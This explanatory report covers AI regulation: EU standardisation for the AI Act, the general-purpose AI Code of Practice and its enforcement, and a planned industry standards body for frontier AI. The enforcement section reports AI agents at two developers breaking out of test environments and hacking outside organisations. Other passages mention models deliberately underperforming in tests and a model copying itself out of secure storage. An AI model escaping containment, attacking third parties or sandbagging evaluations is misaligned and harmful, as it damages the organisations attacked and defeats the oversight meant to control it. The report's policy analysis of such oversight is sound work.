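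Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. An assessor would first read the company's test procedure, then ask for records about this particular program, such as:

- the pass criteria, who approved them, and whether they did so before the test
- the test data, and how closely it resembles real applicants
- the results for the version now on sale, including failed tests
- what the company changed after a failure, and whether it tested the program again
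- the schedule for tests after release

An assessor can check most of this without being an expert in machine learning. For instance, the dates on the documents may show that the company wrote its pass criteria after seeing the results.

However, Smith explains that for most high-risk systems, the Act lets providers check their own quality management systems. An outside organisation called a notified body assesses some biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment that those products already need. BSI, which sells third-party assessments, states in one of its slides that every provider of a high-risk system will have to undergo one. The Act does not require this of every provider. A regulator would probably see the hiring program's records only after something had prompted an investigation, and would then have to disprove compliance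 largely from documents that the company wrote itself.

The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a cited standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its standardisation request. A company whose quality management system meets such a standard still has to show that its program is accurate enough for Article 15 and that its training data satisfies Article 10.

### The October 2025 shortcut

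By autumn 2025 the standards were late, and the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures that their technical boards adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft received a positive vote at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

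Members of JTC 21 objected that skipping the formal vote weakens consensus. Under the normal procedure, a national body can support a draft at the enquiry and expect the committee to address its objections before the formal vote. Without that vote, a body that dislikes one clause has to vote against the whole draft or accept the clause until the next version. ISO skips its final vote only when a draft needs no technical changes. The small drafting group adds to the problem, because the larger working groups receive its texts "for information and final comments" when much of the wording is already fixed.

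CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It had consulted the consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part in standards work. Every draft would still go to its working group and to a public enquiry open to all stakeholders, and JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication.

This answers the fear that the drafts would be secret well, but it answers the objection about consensus less well. The objectors wanted their comments resolved before the text acquired legal force, and a chance to comment does not guarantee that. CEN-CENELEC gave no date for the next versions, and the Commission would have to carry out a new assessment of each one. By the time they appeared, companies would have built their procedures around the first version and might resist changes.

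The national bodies apparently voted on the final text of EN 18286, so it does not show how the shortcut works in practice. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a vote for formal approval closed on 11 June 2026.

### Risk management and the postponed duties

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is further behind. It is meant to cover Article 9, which requires a provider to identify the risks of its system, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its enquiry began in May 2026, about seven months after the one on EN 18286, and would have ended in July or August if it lasted 12 weeks. The standards on data governance, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, and on logging, transparency and human oversight, were also drafts in July, according to Naderi and colleagues. A provider can therefore use a harmonised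 standard for its quality management system, but not yet for the risk management that this system must include.

The EU has amended the AI Act partly because of these delays. In the amendment, dated 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex), legislators cited the late standards among the lessons from the Act's first two years. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act will be fully in effect only then, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms.

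Slow work in a private committee helped to postpone legal duties by 16 months for one group of systems and 12 months for the other. Companies that dislike the duties benefit from such delays, even unintended ones. This gives the Commission a reason to keep common specifications ready as an alternative.

The new dates also weaken the case for skipping formal votes. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation, apparently with a formal vote. At the same pace, the Commission could cite prEN 18228, the risk management standard, in April or May 2027, about seven months before the first duties apply. JTC 21 would have time to answer the comments on it before publication. Companies would have less time to prepare than they would like, but they could start from the enquiry draft.

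### Who takes part in JTC 21

In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants in JTC 21, which had more than 200 experts. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee, according to a survey that began in March 2025.

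The two statements may differ because the membership changed or because experts were counted differently. Experts described themselves in the survey, and those who cared most about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The category of independent experts could also include consultants whose clients are technology companies. Outsiders cannot check because the results are on an internal platform, where the member list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

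Four EU-funded organisations represent other interests, and all four follow the committee's work. The amounts in the table are annual averages for their work on all standards, not only those on AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 |
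| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions |

Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. These groups can propose text and comment on drafts, but national bodies cast the votes, so a trade union that loses an argument in the working group has to persuade standards bodies in many countries. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to contribute. It funds individual experts through a programme called StandICT, which has paid over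 €7 million to more than 900 people, or roughly €8,000 each, enough for some travel and a few weeks of work.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

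Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission both relied on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In 2024 it held that the public interest can require the disclosure of standards that form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the drafting should be open too. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure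 also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission also argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because these would exclude companies that build AI systems. This is a reasonable objection to that rule, since a committee without developers would lack expertise it needs. But the Commission could ask for affiliations to be public without excluding anyone. Underwriters Laboratories named the companies on the panel for UL 4600, and they still took part.

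European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

### Whether the standards leave acceptable risk unstated

Critics of the European standards argue that they specify which procedures companies must follow but not how safe their systems have to be. This is largely true of EN 18286. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men in a test. An assessor could object if the company had set no limit on this gap before the test, or had released the program even though the gap exceeded the limit. If the company had set a limit of five percentage points in advance, the assessor would have neither objection, and EN 18286 has no figure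 for judging whether that limit is too high. A court might still find that the program broke laws against discrimination.

The drafters had little choice but to include procedures, because Article 17 requires them. It also requires providers to manage their resources and define staff responsibilities, and the enquiry draft has clauses on resources and competence. But under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should set requirements for the product, not for a company's competence or resources. The checklist was written for products such as lifts and toys, and a quality management standard cannot literally meet that criterion.

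The criticism matters more for prEN 18228. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. UL 4600 and NIST's framework also leave that decision to each organisation. The European drafters have less freedom, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that leaves room for arbitrary choices. They also have to consider risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 makes it hard for them to use a definition under which a company weighs those risks against its own objectives.

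No single limit would suit both a program that ranks applicants and one that helps decide who receives emergency care. The risk management standard could require each provider to set a limit before testing and justify it by reference to the people affected. Separate standards for particular uses could then give figures for these limits. Technical experts could help write those standards where the harm is physical and measurable, as nuclear engineers did for the temperature of fuel tubes.

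Limits are harder to set for fundamental rights, because how much unequal treatment a society should tolerate is a political question. A committee whose members' affiliations are secret is poorly placed to answer it. Critics who think that industry dominates JTC 21 have reason to be careful about asking it for numerical limits, since these could be lenient and systems that met them would be presumed to comply with the Act. Legislators could set the limits themselves, or the Commission could do so in common specifications, and voters would at least know who had made the decision.

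## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which people can use for many tasks. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, long before any harmonised standard could be ready, so the EU introduced a code of practice for the interim. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in about nine months, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

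### What signing the code does

Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy, and most must also document the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they are among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk.

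Legislators wanted the code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. A standards committee would almost certainly have needed longer. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts described the code as a possible "bridge" to harmonised standards and expected to update it as those standards appeared.

Until then, a provider that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties, while one that does not sign has to show this in some other way. Signing has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because it creates no presumption of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In principle, the Commission could decide that a signatory had followed every measure and still broken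 the Act.

The benefits of signing the code are mostly practical. The National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that companies that did not sign might face more scrutiny. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* quotes the official statement that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory for breaking a commitment unless it shows that the company also broke the Act.

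### Drafting at speed

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, organised the work. The office began with a public consultation that closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

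Participants joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce systemic risk, and governance. The AI Office chose the groups' chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and they could not have a financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and participants could comment but had no vote.

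The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to respond. They received 354 submissions and published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. In that draft's opening statement, they said that they might have left some parts unchanged because they had not got to them yet, and that they might later remove text they had added in response to feedback. A commenter whose proposal was missing could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or run out of time to consider it. The IAEA's comment tables avoid this problem but take much longer to produce.

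The second draft had three layers: commitments, measures for carrying them out, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for checking the measures. The chairs wanted some of these to work as "if-then" rules. If a model had a certain capability, the company would put certain safeguards in place and use indicators to track them.

In March 2025 the chairs dropped the indicators and made the commitments on reporting more precise instead. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that stakeholders should not expect indicators in the final version. Indicators written in early 2025 would probably have gone out of date quickly, but without them the AI Office has fewer fixed criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough and depends more on what the company reports.

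The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and ten in the final text. The chairs moved some of the material into measures and appendices, so the drop overstates how much they removed. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

### Principles, commitments and measures

The safety and security chapter opens with ten recitals, most of which state principles such as proportionality, cooperation and precaution. The ten commitments follow, divided into 32 measures, and four appendices add detail. The chairs wrote "Signatories commit to" and "Signatories will" where ISO would use "shall", because companies take on these obligations voluntarily.

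The rules on serious incidents show how the layers fit together. In the recital, signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that evidence may disappear unless a company starts keeping records before anything goes wrong. Commitment 9 is to track, document and report serious incidents. Measure 9.3 then sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

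- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The AI Office can use a company's records to check whether it met these deadlines. Other measures call only for "appropriate" action, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The company and the AI Office could easily disagree about what that means for a particular model.

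The code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as UL 4600 does for self-driving vehicles. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains why staying within these levels keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risk acceptable. NIST had weakened similar advice in AI 800-1 six months before the code came out.

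A signatory also has to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report is close to a safety case, because it contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the conditions under which that justification would fail. A car company can keep its UL 4600 safety case private, but a signatory has to give its reasoning to a regulator without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

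### How external evaluation changed between drafts

Many developers already hire outsiders to test their models before release. The chairs wanted to make this a general practice but changed what the outsiders would do.

| Version | Place in the text | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A measure for models with systemic risk | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" |
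| Second draft, December 2024 | A separate commitment, number 16 of 21 | "External risk assessment" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A separate commitment | "independent external assessors" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Appendix 3.5, which supports the measure on testing models | "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the first draft, in which the AI Office was one of the possible testers. The second and third drafts referred to assessing risk, which is broader than testing a model, but the final text returned to testing.

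Under the final text of the Code, outside evaluators only have to report test results, so outsiders have no guaranteed role in judging what those results mean for risk. Suppose an outside team finds that a model can carry out six of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack. The team would report that result, and the company would decide whether the model was safe to release. If the team were assessing risk, it could also examine whether the company's conclusion was right.

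The narrower wording suited the industry. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had criticised the external risk assessments in the third draft as burdensome. Many safety researchers had wanted to keep external assessment.

The final text also has two exceptions. Under one, a company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Any model released before the code came out can serve as the reference, even if no outsider tested it, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception should rarely help the developer of a new frontier model, because the new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

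The other exception is for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds no one, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. It must also justify its use of either exception to the AI Office. A company could still discourage applicants by offering poor terms, so the AI Office would need to check those terms.

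Evaluators who do take part have strong formal rights. The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, entitles them to adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chairs gave 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. After release, companies must also give some outside evaluators free access. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

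The provision is also useful for assessing companies that did not sign the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared it with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, which had refused to sign. The comparison appears in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, one of the indicators the institute uses to grade companies.

### Complaints from campaigners and companies

Model providers had meetings with the chairs that other participants did not have. The first workshop for providers was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and others followed. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they had little chance to speak. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21, and the German group LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had used their privileged access to weaken the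 code.

The Act gives providers a special role. The AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The chairs also needed information that only developers had, such as whether giving an outside tester access to a model without safeguards would make the model easier to steal. But the chairs could have obtained some of this information in joint meetings, where critics could have challenged companies' claims about what was feasible.

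Several provisions became weaker. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the chairs made this optional in the third. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks and gives discrimination as an example, but a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

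The second draft had a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. The final text lists not retaliating against them as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. The chairs said in a statement on the final text that existing legal protections were limited, and they asked the AI Office to set up a reporting channel.

Companies complained that the code was too strict. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act is most plausible for external evaluation. The Act's recitals mention "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, whereas the code calls for both unless an exception applies. A company that objects can decline to sign and show compliance in another way, but this option helps little if the AI Office judges every company by the code.

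The chairs said only that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and did not say which changes came from which comments. The drafts support the campaigners' claim that the text became less demanding on these points, but not their claim that the workshops were the reason. Lawyers checking the drafts against the Act could also have objected to some of the same provisions.

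### A requirement that moves with the science

The chairs rarely named open questions as directions for development. Instead, they told providers to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and defined the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers accept as the best method at the time, so if the chairs had required only that, providers could have kept the standard low by agreeing to do little.

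If researchers published a much better way to detect a model that deliberately performs badly in tests, NIST would have to revise a practice guide to recommend it. Signatories to the EU code already have to use state-of-the-art techniques against this kind of deception, so they would have to adopt the new method, or one at least as good, without any change to the code.

However, nobody announces when a method becomes the state of the art. Companies must record why they chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. Much of the relevant research also takes place inside the companies, so they may know about a better method before the regulator does.

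Requiring the "state of the art" works poorly where even the best method is inadequate. Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The code accepts a rating such as "moderate", so a company can comply even if nobody knows how to derive a probability from its tests. The safety margin is meant to allow for this uncertainty, but the company chooses its size. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, later led the review that found no scientific consensus on several problems in frontier AI risk management. If the code had listed estimating probabilities as a direction for development, readers would have known that the method is missing, and funders could have seen what research was needed.

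Some lists also mix established practices with goals that haven't been achieved, and a reader who doesn't know the field cannot tell which is which. The examples of safeguards in Measure 5.1 include filtering a model's answers, which companies do routinely, and "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which remain a research goal for frontier models.

Companies may depart from some of the Code's details. Samwald and colleagues write that if a provider can show that a more efficient approach is at least as safe, others should consider adopting it. The rule is stricter for security. A company that omits a listed protection, such as encrypting a stored model, must achieve the same objective another way and justify the substitute in its Model Report.

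The code needs regular review as well as flexible wording to stay current. The chairs recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases, and had wanted the Commission to present a mechanism for this together with the final text. Signatories also have to reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months and usually update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

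The most urgent revision may be to change which providers must follow the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs wrote the chapter for about five to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Rules that suit a company with thousands of staff could then apply to much smaller companies whose models are far behind the most advanced ones. The Commission can raise the threshold without rewriting the code.

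### Signatories and refusals

More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Google signed while warning that the code and the Act could slow Europe's use of AI, and Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

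Companies can sign the code's chapters separately, so a company can accept the rules on catastrophic risk and reject those on copyright. This option is probably why xAI signed the safety chapter. It also makes the phrase "has signed the code" ambiguous, so a customer needs to ask which chapters a supplier accepted.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The rules for these evaluations, including how the Commission appoints independent experts, took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*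 page.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says that the office now expects companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower tool, as the chairs had asked.

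The European Commission's AI Office still has fewer safety staff than the 100-person unit some had supported. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported in 2026 that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety. They have to read long technical reports from companies with far larger research teams.

The first serious cases concern two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible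 for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, all of which are subjects of the code.

In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December that formal investigations of the two companies could begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Signing the code has evidently not protected either company from scrutiny. It may still affect how the Commission treats them, and The EU AI Act Newsletter lists the treatment of signatories among the choices that will determine how seriously companies take the rules.

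The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers disagree. The code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, and lists isolated test environments among its security measures. If those lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken those commitments during testing without the Commission being able to fine them.

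## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and other industry efforts

OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon face formal EU investigations, are planning a standards body with Google. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

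Most of the public information about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to that news site. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but by early December they had apparently not announced a launch, a board or a draft standard.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal on 14 July, calling for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises how it would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work,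 they could not deploy a model in the US without going through it.

That last step needs a government. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic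 to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. SAFA is therefore a fallback. Its founders modelled it on a government-backed organisation, then lost the government's support.

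### Planned work and possible leaders

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which would turn principles into recommended practices. For example, a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" could become instructions on which tests to run, how long before release to run them, and who has to see the results.

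The founders have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre at NIST. The centre already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

The working group has discussed several people as chief executive, chair or scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Nobody had yet contacted some of these people, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports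 that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job.

People who had served presidents of both parties could help SAFA survive a change of government. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board shows how hard it is to find an adviser who knows frontier models well and has no ties to the companies that build them.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, supervises it. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally cannot stay in that business.

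| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC | None |
| Membership | In effect compulsory | Voluntary, with the rules on who can join still undecided |
| Making rules | The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment and generally has to approve them | No published procedure |
| Inspections | FINRA's examiners can demand records and question staff | SAFA would support outside tests and might run its own |
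| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Founders have not set out any |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Former officials are among the candidates, but there is no reported rule on balance |
| Funding | Industry | Probably industry, as Hassabis proposed |
| Appeals | To a FINRA panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |

Suppose that two weeks before a model's planned release, testers find it can break into hospital networks. Under the later stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could not release it in the US. SAFA could warn the developer, publish the result or expel the developer, but it could not block the release. An expelled developer might lose some cautious customers, which may or may not change its decision.

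SAFA could copy several of FINRA's features without new law. It could publish draft standards, answer comments in writing, give independent members a majority on the board, and let companies and outsiders appeal. Members could also agree by contract to accept inspections and pay fines. But a company that disliked a decision could resign, and only legislation can prevent that.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to verify what companies do. If either passed, those organisations would need testing methods and qualified auditors, and SAFA could supply standards for both. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies,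 which would leave SAFA with less to do.

Even an exact copy of FINRA might not suit frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by NIST's former chief AI adviser, compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It also points out that a FINRA examination has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies.

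The article recommends keeping three functions separate: writing the specifications, building the test infrastructure and carrying out the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry should pay for the specifications, while AI companies could help pay for the infrastructure. This would partly answer Hassabis, who wanted mostly industry funding because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and staff. Writing a standard costs far less than running the tests, so a foundation or government could realistically pay for it.

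### Auditors before standards

While the companies planned SAFA, the White House reached its own agreement with a larger group. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points include internal controls, independent audits and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

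Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The dates that the White House published on 3 December answer the question of when companies have to act. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

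- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. SAFA's qualifications for auditors will come later still, if they appear at all. For now, each company chooses its auditor and writes the rules for its own audit. If six auditors each reported that their client met its own standards, readers would not be able to compare the results.

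### How companies' own safety frameworks score

SAFA would start from commitments that companies have already published, mainly in their safety frameworks for catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies to find out what the companies promise.

The researchers, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% if the text did not mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and a colleague scored the fourth. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers weighted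 the criteria within each group by importance and counted the four groups equally.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind, the third company behind SAFA, scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
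|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as "an aspirational benchmark", not a measure of what AI companies do now or could achieve. Other industries developed their practices over decades, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The scores also reflect only what companies wrote. A company with good unpublished procedures would score too low, and one that set its danger threshold far too high could still earn credit for having a threshold. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has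 since replaced.

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is therefore more informative than the absolute scores. An average company could triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors have already published. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Other companies could appoint one without new research, so a standard could recommend it immediately.

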